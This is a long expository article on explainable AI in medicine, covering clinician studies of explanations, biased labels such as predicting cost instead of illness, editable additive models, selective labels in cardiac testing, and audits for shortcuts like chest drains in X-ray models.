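An explanation in medical terms may be easier to check than a similar image. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues trained a network to detect the features dermatologists use to tell melanomas from harmless moles. The network names the features it finds and marks them on the image. The researchers asked 76 dermatologists to diagnose 16 images with only the network's predictions, then the same images with explanations.

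With explanations, the dermatologists' balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013). Of the 76 dermatologists, 34 did better, 20 did worse and 22 did not change. Because explanations always came second, some of the gain may come from seeing the images twice. The accuracy figures also combine cases where the system was right and cases where it was wrong, so they don't show whether the dermatologists caught more errors. Eye tracking showed that they fixed their gaze on more points when they disagreed with the system. They may have been checking its advice, though more fixations can also indicate confusion.

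Language models can write a fluent reason for almost any diagnosis. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested how explanations affected 623 lay people who had to tell melanomas from harmless moles in 12 photographs. Everyone saw a network's predictions, ten of them right and two wrong. Some also saw a heat map, similar images with the predicted diagnosis, or an explanation written by GPT-4V, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with judging the photographs alone.

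| Display | Model right | Model wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Prediction and heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Prediction and similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Prediction and written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The displays that helped most when the model was right did the most harm when it was wrong, as would happen if they simply made people more likely to agree with it. The differences between the first three rows are small, but written explanations led to a significantly larger loss than predictions alone (p = 0.035). Written explanations came out best overall only because the model was right five times out of six. If the gains and losses stayed the same, all four displays would do more harm than good with a model that was right less than about 61% of the time. Below about 58%, written explanations would be worse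 than predictions alone.

The written explanations were also not faithful in any useful sense, because a separate network made the prediction and GPT-4V then wrote a justification to fit it. When the network misclassified an unusual mole as a melanoma, GPT-4V described the mole's uneven shape and colour as signs of melanoma. A reader could learn from such a text what melanomas look like, but not what the prediction depended on.

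Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task, in which they typed their own diagnoses for a wide range of skin conditions. Predictions alone raised the share of correct first diagnoses by 25.8 percentage points and written explanations raised it by 17.7, but the difference was not significant. Wrong predictions hardly changed the physicians' accuracy with either display. The researchers conclude that physicians resist bad advice. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe quotes Xu's explanation that a clinician "already has a diagnosis in mind" and checks the AI against their training.

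The accuracy figures are weak evidence for this conclusion. Working alone, the physicians got only 11.5% of first diagnoses right, so their accuracy could not fall much further. A physician who replaced their own wrong diagnosis with the model's wrong one would score the same as one who ignored the model. Researchers would need to count how often physicians switched to the model's wrong answer to tell these cases apart. But medical students relied on the model more than physicians did on the same task, which is some evidence that experience helps.

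In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) counted how often doctors gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and scans. The ranges in the table cover cases with correct and incorrect GPT-4 explanations.

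| GPT-4's output | GPT-4 correct | Radiologists who agreed when it was right | Radiologists who agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, most likely first | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Diagnosis with step-by-step reasons | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasons for a diagnosis were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Radiologists agreed with wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasons as without them, though Spitzer and colleagues think the reasons helped them identify GPT-4's errors. With the reasons, radiologists agreed with correct diagnoses more often. GPT-4 was also more accurate when asked to reason step by step.

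The step-by-step format still did best after the researchers adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right. It had no significant advantage when they kept only the cases in which all three outputs were right or all three were wrong, but this removed many of the cases where the format could matter. GPT-4 made only four to seven errors per format, so the figures for wrong advice depend on a few patients.

The lists of five did worst. Radiologists mostly agreed with the top diagnosis even when it was wrong, although the correct one was further down the list in three of those seven cases. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five seems complete, so doctors stop considering other possibilities. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models should make fewer errors on such cases. But doctors may check a usually reliable model less carefully, so the remaining errors would not necessarily be easier to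 catch.

### Heat maps that exposed a biased model

Nicolson and colleagues describe heat maps as the most common explanation in medical imaging. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* (2026), a systematic review, rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without help, 87.7% with a model's predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and heat maps. The further improvement from adding heat maps was not significant.

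A more direct test is to give doctors a model with a known fault and a heat map that shows the fault. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, ran this test with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure that included symptoms, test results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was a cause.

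Every participant assessed two patients without AI, then six with a model's predictions. A random half of the participants also saw heat maps. For three of the six patients, the predictions came from a reasonably accurate model, and for the other three from a deliberately biased one. One version of the biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Another gave a high probability of heart failure to anyone with a body mass index of 30 or more, according to BiotechHunter's copy of the trial's registration, *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*.

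According to the University of Michigan's account, the researchers created the age bias by training a network to predict age and presenting its output as a prediction of pneumonia. The network's heat maps highlighted the collarbones, ribs and spine, where bone density indicates a patient's age. Pneumonia is a lung infection, so a clinician who understood the map had good reason to reject the prediction.

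| Model | Change in accuracy with predictions only | Change with predictions and heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points (95% CI 0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 points (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 points (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 points (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The changes are relative to the participants' 73.0% accuracy without AI. With predictions alone, the biased model reduced accuracy by almost four times as much as the standard model raised it. Heat maps recovered only 2.3 points of the loss, which was not significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the heat maps might have recovered more than half of the loss, though not all of it, or made it slightly worse.

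These heat maps correctly highlighted the bones, so unfaithful explanations can't account for the result. Jabbour said that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it conveys. Someone who doesn't know that a network can estimate age from bones might dismiss a highlighted collarbone as noise. Each participant also saw only three biased predictions, mixed with three better ones, so they had little chance to notice that the highlighted bones were associated with old age.

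A real shortcut could be easier or harder to recognise than these artificial ones. According to the trial's registration, the display also showed a heat map only when the model's score was above 50, which would be a limitation in a hospital. Wiens, one of the researchers, gives the example of a model that learns to underestimate heart failure in women because they were underdiagnosed in the training data. If such a model wrongly gave a woman a score of 50 or below, her doctor would see no heat map.

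### The dispute over explaining single cases

Two years before these results were published, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (2021) that the available explanation methods were unlikely to deliver the trust, transparency and protection against bias people expected from them in the care of individual patients. They argued that rigorous testing, on both the developer's own data and data from elsewhere, would serve those goals more directly.

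Part of the problem is that a heat map leaves out the reason for a prediction, so doctors have to supply it and may assume that a map covering a diseased lung reflects the disease. In *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), Babic and colleagues make the related argument that when an explanation is added afterwards, the opaque model still makes the prediction, but users get the impression that they understand it. They call this "ersatz understanding", according to HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*.

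Babic and colleagues direct this criticism at explanations added to opaque models, not at the transparent models Rudin advocates. If a points score for pneumonia gave ten points for being over 80 and one for a fever, a doctor could object to those weights without knowing anything about neural networks.

Doctors may not use what a transparent model shows them. Nicolson's network calculated its estimates from prototypes, but showing these to doctors brought no significant improvement. Jabbour's heat maps gave doctors information about the bias, but most of the harm remained. These studies are not a fair test of Rudin's proposal, because prototype networks are much harder to follow than a points score. A fair test would be to give doctors a points score with a deliberately bad rule and see whether they reject its advice.

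Other researchers defend explanations but want to design them better. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) respond to doubts about the reliability of current methods in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, and argue that healthcare still needs explanations. One reason to agree is that testing measures a model's average performance, while a doctor has to decide about one patient. A model that is right 95% of the time is still wrong about one patient in 20, and the test results don't identify which one. Explanations would be a useful addition to testing if they helped doctors find that patient, but studies need to show that they do. In these experiments, the clearest effect of explanations was often to make people agree with the model more or feel more confident.

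Xu and colleagues recommend that doctors commit to a diagnosis before seeing the model's, and that the display also show similar cases or conflicting features when the two diagnoses differ. They found that people who saw the model's prediction first seemed more likely to defer to it, but final accuracy was about the same in either order. They did not test the second proposal, which seems promising because it would direct doctors' attention to cases where either they or the model must be wrong.

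The disagreement is narrower than the titles of these papers suggest. In a talk reported by the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi said that explanations can and should be used to audit and monitor models for flaws and biases. An auditor can compare explanations across many patients and take time to test a suspicion, while a doctor usually has to make a decision about one patient.

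### What a doctor can notice with one patient

A doctor is most likely to catch an error when the explanation contradicts something they can check. For example, the cirrhosis patient had an enlarged liver, but the matching prototypes specified a normal one. A heat map centred on a chest drain is another example, if the doctor knows that the drain treats collapsed lung. The doctor may also have information that the model lacks, such as the patient's history or a recent test result.

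Many faults give no such warning. A heat map looks reassuring if the spurious signal is in the same place as the disease, and an explanation may be no help if the signal is too subtle for people to see. A fault that affects a group of patients is also hard to notice one patient at a time. Suppose a model wrongly flags pneumonia in 30% of healthy patients over 80 and 10% of younger ones. A doctor who sees ten healthy patients over 80 has a 38% chance of getting two or fewer false alarms, a number that probably wouldn't seem unusual. An auditor with 500 such patients would expect about 150 false alarms, compared with 50 at the younger patients' rate.

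Hospitals can still use what doctors notice by recording which predictions doctors reject and why. One odd heat map means little, but 20 reports of heat maps highlighting collarbones would justify an investigation. These reports would probably still not reveal a badly chosen target label, such as the cost of care, because each input that predicts cost can look medically sensible.

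## Checking whether the model was trained to predict the right thing

A model can predict its label accurately from sensible inputs and still direct help to the wrong patients if the developers chose the wrong label. They therefore have to examine the label itself, preferably before they train the model.

### The target check

The check has four steps:

1. Write down the outcome that matters for the decision, ignoring for now what data are available. For a programme that gives extra care to the sickest patients, this is how ill each patient will be.
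2. Write down exactly what the database contains, such as "total insurance payments this year" rather than "health".
3. List everything else that affects the record, including access to care, treatment, billing and who gets tested.
4. Compare the record with a separate measure of the outcome, in each group of patients that the third step suggests might differ.

The third step requires knowledge of how hospitals work. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) lists underdiagnosis caused by substandard care among the sources of biased medical labels. According to *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine*, recorded diagnoses also depend on doctors' judgement and local resources, so a diagnosis can be more common in one group even if the disease is not. Instruments can cause the same problem. Pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through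 the skin, vary in accuracy between racial groups.

For the fourth step, *Guiding principles to address the impact of algorithm bias* offers the standard that patients with the same score should have the same basic needs.

Suppose two patients each have five active chronic conditions. One sees specialists regularly and costs $12,000 a year. The other gets less care and costs $7,000. If a programme enrols everyone with a predicted cost above $10,000, it takes the first patient and leaves out the second, even if the model predicts both costs exactly. Enrolling everyone with at least four conditions would include both.

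### Predicting cost to find sick patients

The commercial program studied in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* had this problem on a large scale. The researchers obtained its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital. The program calculated each score from the previous year's insurance claims, without using race. The hospital automatically selected patients who scored above the 97th percentile for extra care, and asked doctors to consider enrolling their patients who scored above the 55th.

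The researchers then compared Black and White patients with the same scores, first on cost and then on illness.

| Patients with similar scores | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The program passes the comparison on cost but fails the one on illness because Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions.

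The number of recorded conditions is an imperfect measure too, because a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses. So the researchers also compared test results. At the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes and high blood pressure (systolic pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher), and worse results for kidney failure, anaemia and cholesterol.

To measure the effect of the label, the researchers trained three new models that differed only in what they predicted. The table describes the held-back patients each model placed in the top 3%.

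| Target label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among the patients selected. This group accounted for about a quarter less of the total cost but about 40% more of the illness. None of the three models came close to the study's much higher figure of 46.5%. That figure comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the difference in health disappeared.

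The program's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a label that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

Doctors had corrected very little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. Their share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had enrolled patients at random within each score level, and 26.9% if it had chosen the patients with the most predicted conditions at each level.

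A recent reanalysis supports changing the label. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) compares two simple linear models that differ only in whether they predict cost or the number of conditions. Predicting conditions instead of cost reduced the racial gap by 0.47 conditions (interval 0.35 to 0.58), in a population that averaged 1.35 conditions. Developers may not need a full dataset to choose between labels. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents a tool, AEquity, that compared the same three labels using 1,024 patients, 3% of those available.

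A hospital wants its programme to enrol the patients who will benefit most from extra care. If it selects patients by predicted illness, it still has to assume that the sickest will benefit most. To test that assumption, it would need to compare similar patients with and without the extra care.

### Why a faithful explanation can miss the problem

Even a faithful explanation contains no information about how well the label matches the outcome that matters.

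The number of outpatient visits a patient made in the previous year reflects access to care as well as illness. In the hospital's data, Black patients averaged 4.31 outpatient visits a year and White patients 4.94, although Black patients had more active illnesses (1.90 compared with 1.20). If an explanation showed that more visits raise a cost model's prediction, a doctor would probably approve, since sick people tend to see doctors more often. But access and illness both help to predict cost, so training a model to predict cost doesn't require separating them, and removing race from the inputs doesn't remove the difference in access.

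An explanation can reveal a bad target if the mismatch produces a pattern that contradicts medical knowledge. This happened with asthma and pneumonia.

### Asthma and death from pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1990s research project that compared methods for predicting which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The project rejected them because a rule-based model had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death, and the researchers were sure that the networks had learned it too.

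The extra treatment behind this pattern was usually direct admission to intensive care. Caruana (2017) adds in *Transparent ML* that patients with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. The researchers could have corrected the networks for asthma, but nobody knew what similar patterns the networks contained. They chose logistic regression, in which a researcher could change the weight for asthma directly.

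The recorded deaths are the wrong target, since the hospital needed to know each patient's risk at home. Replacing the target is harder here than in the cost example, because the records contain few untreated patients with asthma, and withholding care to find out what happens would be unethical.

Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a generalised additive model (GAM), which gives every input its own curve and adds up the results:

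g(E[y]) = β + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ)

Here y is 1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise, so E[y] is the probability of death. The function g converts a probability p into log odds, log(p / (1 − p)). The baseline β is the same for everyone, and fⱼ(xⱼ) is the number of points the curve for input j assigns to the patient's value. Logistic regression has the same form but allows only straight lines, while a GAM's curves can take almost any shape.

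A baseline of −2.2 corresponds to a 10% risk of death. In the pneumonia model, being 86 years old adds about 0.35. If asthma subtracts 0.3 and the contributions of the patient's other values add up to zero, the total is −2.15, a risk of 10.4%. Without the asthma term, the total would be −1.85, a risk of 13.6%.

The researchers' version also includes a few terms for pairs of inputs, such as age and cancer. They trained it on records from a dataset of 14,199 patients, with 46 inputs for each patient. Its AUC of 0.857 was the highest of the five methods they compared, although the differences were small. The model has 56 terms, and a doctor can view each one as a graph. Together, these terms and the baseline account for the whole prediction.

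The graph for asthma shows a lower predicted risk for patients with asthma. The graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain show the same pattern, and Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* suggests that the original neural network had also learned misleading patterns about chest pain and heart disease. Nobody noticed because the rule-based model had no rules about either. Explaining one model with another can therefore miss serious faults.

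Other curves reflected how staff had collected the data. Risk was lower for patients with no recorded result for blood urea nitrogen, a kidney test, probably because doctors rarely order it for people who look well. The heart-rate curve was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute. The researchers found that the data contained no heart rates in that range, apparently because staff had recorded all normal heart rates as zero.

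### Editing the curves

Because a GAM adds its terms together, a doctor can change one curve without changing the others. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a program for making these edits. Users can select part of a curve and drag it up or down, smooth it, make it rise steadily or set it to zero. The program immediately recalculates the model's accuracy, overall and for the patients affected, and shows which other characteristics those patients share. It also saves each edit with a note, so users can explain or undo it.

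Wang and colleagues used it with a physician to edit the pneumonia model. They set the effect of asthma to zero, which gives patients with asthma an average risk. The curve for age fell steeply after 100, so they changed it to give the oldest patients the same risk as slightly younger ones. This lowered overall accuracy by 0.0004 and added two false alarms among the 28 patients affected, who were disproportionately women.

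Accuracy on the original records can't show whether such an edit is right, because those records contain the same misleading outcomes. If patients with asthma survived because of intensive care, an edit that raises their predicted risk will make the model fit the records less well, even if it makes the model safer to use.

Editing a model can also hide a problem in the data. Once someone flattens the asthma curve, a later reviewer will see no sign that treatment affected the recorded deaths, though the same effect may remain in the model's other terms, such as chronic lung disease. If someone had smoothed the odd heart-rate curve into a plausible shape, the researchers might never have discovered how staff had recorded normal values.

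Some data scientists who tried GAM Changer had related concerns. One thought that retraining a model until it learned the expected pattern was more objective than editing it. Another warned that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want". Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards can't rule out harmful or malicious edits. The saved history helps if reviewers look at the original curves as well as the edited ones.

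The model in the team's second medical example has a fault that editing its curves cannot fix. A physician trained a GAM on data from 26,564 children to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The label recorded whether each child received treatment for sepsis, but Wang and colleagues describe the model as predicting two different quantities: whether children *should* receive treatment and, elsewhere, their risk of dying from sepsis. If doctors missed a case and did not treat it, that child is labeled as healthy.

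The physician removed a dip in predicted risk between 103 and 104°F, which may have arisen because doctors waited to see whether medicine would bring the fever down. The edit is reasonable, but it corrects the one place where the label visibly depended on doctors' decisions. To check the rest of the model, the hospital would need a separate measure of sepsis, such as expert review of treated and untreated children's records.

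Editing the model is easier to justify in the asthma case, where no better label is available, than in the cost case, where the hospital already has data on illness. In both cases, developers should check the target first so that they know what they are correcting.

### Labels that exist only for tested patients

Sometimes the label is missing for most of the patients on whom a hospital will use the model. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, studied this problem in acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart that includes heart attacks and unstable angina. Doctors confirm it by catheterisation, passing a thin tube into the heart's arteries, but they do this only for selected patients. Some forms show clearly on an ECG, but the ECG may be normal in a patient with unstable angina.

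The researchers trained three ECG models on catheterised patients to predict who would receive a stent or bypass surgery within 10 days. Among catheterised patients, the AUCs were 0.740 to 0.770. The researchers then applied the models to patients for whom doctors had ordered neither catheterisation nor a stress test. These patients had no stent or surgery label, so the researchers checked whether the scores predicted a major cardiovascular event within 30 days. The AUCs were 0.381 to 0.478, all below 0.5, which means the models tended to give higher scores to patients who were less likely to have an event.

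An invented example shows how this can happen. Of 1,000 patients with normal ECGs, 50 have a form of the disease that the ECG can't show. Doctors test 40 of these 50 because of their symptoms, but only 40 of the other 950. Another 1,000 patients have abnormal ECGs, and 350 of them have the disease. Doctors test 80% of those with the disease and 80% of those without it.

| ECG | Disease among tested patients | Disease among untested patients |
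|---|---|---|
| Normal | 40 of 80 (50%) | 10 of 920 (1%) |
| Abnormal | 280 of 800 (35%) | 70 of 200 (35%) |

Among tested patients, a normal ECG means a higher risk, because doctors rarely test someone with a normal ECG unless they have another reason for concern. A model trained on these patients learns this pattern, but among untested patients a normal ECG means a lower risk. More training data from tested patients would not help, and Schubert and colleagues show in a simulation that the problem arises even when the risk estimates for tested patients are perfect.

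They propose choosing a label that the input can reveal. They trained further models on a Chinese dataset of 18,909 patients who had all had their heart's arteries imaged. When they applied these models to the untested patients in the first dataset, those trained on forms of the disease visible on an ECG had AUCs of 0.680 to 0.709, compared with 0.310 for the model trained on unstable angina.

The 30-day events are themselves a proxy, because some patients with a missed coronary syndrome have no event and other patients have one for a different reason. The models' scores on tested and untested patients are not directly comparable, because they use different outcomes. But noise in the proxy would normally push an AUC towards 0.5, so it does not easily explain a value of 0.310.

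A model trained on a narrower label that covers only visible forms of the disease will miss many patients with unstable angina, so a doctor should not cancel further tests because of a low score. Before using such a model, a hospital could follow a sample of patients whom doctors chose not to test and check whether those with higher scores turn out to be sicker.

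## Auditing which signals a model relies on

A model trained on the right target label can still predict it from the wrong evidence. Developers or hospitals can check for this with an audit in four steps:

1. List suspect signals with clinicians who know how staff take the images and treat the patients.
2. Compare the model's performance on patients with and without each signal.
3. Look for signals missing from the list, using explanations and the model's errors.
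4. Change each suspected signal in the images, keep everything else the same, and see whether the predictions change.

The first two steps need only the model's predictions, so a hospital can apply them to a product it has bought. The last step is necessary because the others show only associations. Patients with a chest drain, for instance, may also have a larger lung collapse, or be in intensive care, where staff use a different X-ray machine.

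### Signals to suspect

The list can start with shortcuts that researchers have already found. Zech and colleagues, who noticed the metal tokens on pneumonia X-rays, measured how much a model could gain from knowing the hospital in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018). A simple model that ignored the images and used only each hospital system's pneumonia rate reached an AUC of 0.861 on combined test images from two sources with very different rates. They warn that the same problem can arise within one hospital if intensive care and outpatient clinics use different scanners, so the scanner and the ward belong on the list.

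*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* built and audited hundreds of models, according to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays*. The models did worse on new datasets, which prompted a search for the shortcuts responsible. Many training sets of the time took their COVID-19 images from one source and the rest from another, so any trace of the source predicted the label. An auditor should therefore check whether the sick and healthy patients in a dataset came from the same place.

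Treatment and preparation also leave traces in medical images. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 study by Winkler and colleagues on surgical skin markings as an example of a shortcut in melanoma detection. Doctors may draw on the skin around a mole they are worried about, and a network can learn to associate the ink with cancer. Clinicians are likely to know of similar local habits that a developer would not guess from the files.

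### Comparing patients with and without the signal

Suppose a hospital tests a model on 1,000 chest X-rays, of which 200 show a collapsed lung. Doctors have already put a chest drain into 160 of these 200 patients, and 40 of the other 800 have a drain for a different reason. A model that only detects drains would give these results:

| | Drain | No drain |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | 160 flagged correctly | 40 missed |
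| No collapsed lung | 40 flagged wrongly | 760 cleared correctly |

The model's sensitivity is 80% (160 of 200), its specificity is 95% (760 of 800) and its accuracy is 92%. But it misses all 40 patients with an untreated collapsed lung, the only ones whose doctors might not already know about the condition.

The auditor can expose the fault by calculating sensitivity separately for treated (100%) and untreated (0%) patients. Comparing AUCs takes more care because the result depends on which healthy patients the auditor uses.

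| Patients with a collapsed lung | Patients without one | AUC of the drain detector |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 | All 800 | 0.875 |
| 160 with a drain | All 800 | 0.975 |
| 40 without a drain | All 800 | 0.475 |
| 160 with a drain | 40 with a drain | 0.5 |
| 40 without a drain | 760 without a drain | 0.5 |

Comparing both groups with all 800 healthy patients reveals a very large gap in AUC. If the auditor also splits the healthy patients by drain, the gap disappears, because a drain detector can't distinguish between patients who all have drains or all lack them. The auditor can then spot the problem by checking whether the AUC for all patients is much higher than the AUC in either group.

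The untreated group also has to be large enough to estimate sensitivity precisely. If a better model found 24 of the 40 untreated patients, its sensitivity would be 60%, but with a 95% confidence interval of about 45% to 75%.

### The published evidence on chest drains

A radiologist discovered the drain problem by looking at a model's mistakes. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) audited a network trained on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 X-rays. The radiologist noticed that many of the collapsed lungs the network had missed had no drain. He then labelled every collapsed lung in the test set and found a drain in 80% of them. When the network flagged a collapsed lung, it was right 90% of the time in the group with drains and 60% of the time in the group without.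 The researchers note that an untreated collapsed lung can be fatal, while a treated one is usually harmless.

*Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (Jiménez-Sánchez et al., 2022) found a similar gap in a second public collection, CheXpert. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal et al., 2026) tested a network trained on both X-rays and radiology reports.

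| Study | Images | AUC, all | AUC, with drains | AUC, without drains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oakden-Rayner and colleagues | ChestX-ray14 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* | CheXpert | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues | ChestX-ray14 | 0.839 | 0.840 | 0.812 |

The small gap in the last row is hard to interpret. The patient counts suggest that the researchers also split the healthy patients by drain, so even a model that detected only drains would have shown no gap. But the AUC was no higher for all patients than for the drain group, which suggests that drains contributed little to the predictions.

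Unreliable drain labels could also explain this result. People had checked for drains only in the X-rays with a collapsed lung, and a second network labelled the rest. It labelled 46% of patients without a collapsed lung as having a drain, which seems far too many. The researchers also show three images that were labelled as having no drain even though one is visible. They picked these images as examples, so the error rate is unknown.

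Other studies depend on automatic labels too, because most X-ray collections don't record drains. The drain detector in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) had an AUC of 0.84 on just 60 test images, so the researchers kept only its most confident labels. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) reports a detector with 100% sensitivity and 97.1% accuracy. Its test images came from the same hand-labelled set of collapsed lungs, so these figures don't measure how often it falsely detects drains in other patients. An auditor who relies on such a detector should have someone check a random sample of its labels for patients both with and without the disease.

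Many models use chest drains as a shortcut for detecting collapsed lung. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) tested MedCLIP and five similar networks without training them further. They used an adjusted precision-recall score that is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect model. Five of the six networks scored higher on images with drains, by 0.09 to 0.30. The exception, CXR-CLIP, had an AUC of 0.45 for collapsed lung on another dataset, slightly worse than guessing, so its lack of a gap is no evidence that it avoids the shortcut.

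Drains can also make a model look biased against one sex. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) compared model performance for men and women on CheXpert, where the two groups have drains at different rates. The difference in performance was significant in the original data (p < 0.001) but not when the same share of men and women had drains (p > 0.1). A developer who saw only the first result might have collected more X-rays of the disadvantaged sex, which would not have stopped the model from relying on drains.

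A model can detect collapsed lungs without relying on chest tubes. In *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* (2020), competing models lost 5.3% to 8.8% of their AUC on images without chest tubes, while the researchers' own model did about as well as before. The researchers then used their model and a program that reads radiology reports to search 20,000 studies for collapsed lungs that the reports didn't mention, and a radiologist confirmed nine.

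### Searching for signals that are not on the list

Reviewing errors, as the radiologist did, is the simplest way to find an unlisted signal, but it depends on someone noticing the pattern. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried to automate the search. They used k-means to group the embeddings of all the test images with a collapsed lung, then compared a group with many errors to a group with few. Drains appeared in 17% of the high-error group and 84% of the low-error group, so a person looking through them would probably have spotted the difference. The method failed on bone X-rays, where metal implants appeared in 29% of one group and 26% of the other.

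#### Clustering heat maps

An auditor can also cluster the explanations instead of the images. Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced this method, spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019). It works as follows:

1. Make a heat map for every image in a class. SpRAy uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the network's output score back through the layers and divides it among the pixels that contributed.
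2. Shrink each map to a coarse grid by adding up the values in each square.
3. Measure how similar every pair of maps is.
4. Use spectral clustering, which treats the maps as points joined by links and looks for groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them.
5. Have a person look at each group and work out what the network was using.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) demonstrates SpRAy on handwritten digits. The researchers coloured half of the zeros red and left all other digits white. The heat maps for zeros formed two clusters, one where the network relied on colour and one where it relied on shape. Someone who checked a few white zeros would have seen nothing wrong. For large datasets, *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) adds a step that plots each heat map as a point on a two-dimensional chart,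 where an auditor can see the clusters.

Auditors can use SpRAy without first listing the signals they suspect, but a signal must leave a recognisable pattern in the heat maps for SpRAy to find it. A hospital tag that is always in the same corner should produce a clear cluster. A chest drain may be harder to find because it can enter the body at different points and overlap the collapsed lung.

#### Counterfactual images read by dermatologists

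A heat map is even less useful if the signal is the colour of the whole photograph. In the 2023 preprint *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues used counterfactual images to audit five models that distinguish melanoma from harmless lesions. Two were smartphone apps and three were academic models. Developers of other well-known models declined to share them in full.

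DeGrave and colleagues trained ten image generators, one for each model on each of two datasets. Each generator altered real photographs to produce pairs of images, one that the model classified as benign and one that it classified as malignant. The researchers modified an earlier method so that the generators would change only features that moved the prediction in the intended direction. They discarded images that had visible flaws or lacked the intended effect. Two dermatologists then independently examined the pairs in random order, without knowing which image was which, and recorded every difference they saw across thousands of images.

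All five models depended on how dark the lesion was, and the dermatologists noted this difference in most pairs. Some models also used features from medical textbooks, such as an irregular network of pigment. But the dermatologists found several signals outside the lesion:

- A pinker image made some models more likely to predict melanoma and others less likely. For one model, 42% of the pairs in one dataset differed in this way.
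- Hair on the surrounding skin usually pushed predictions towards benign in images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin.
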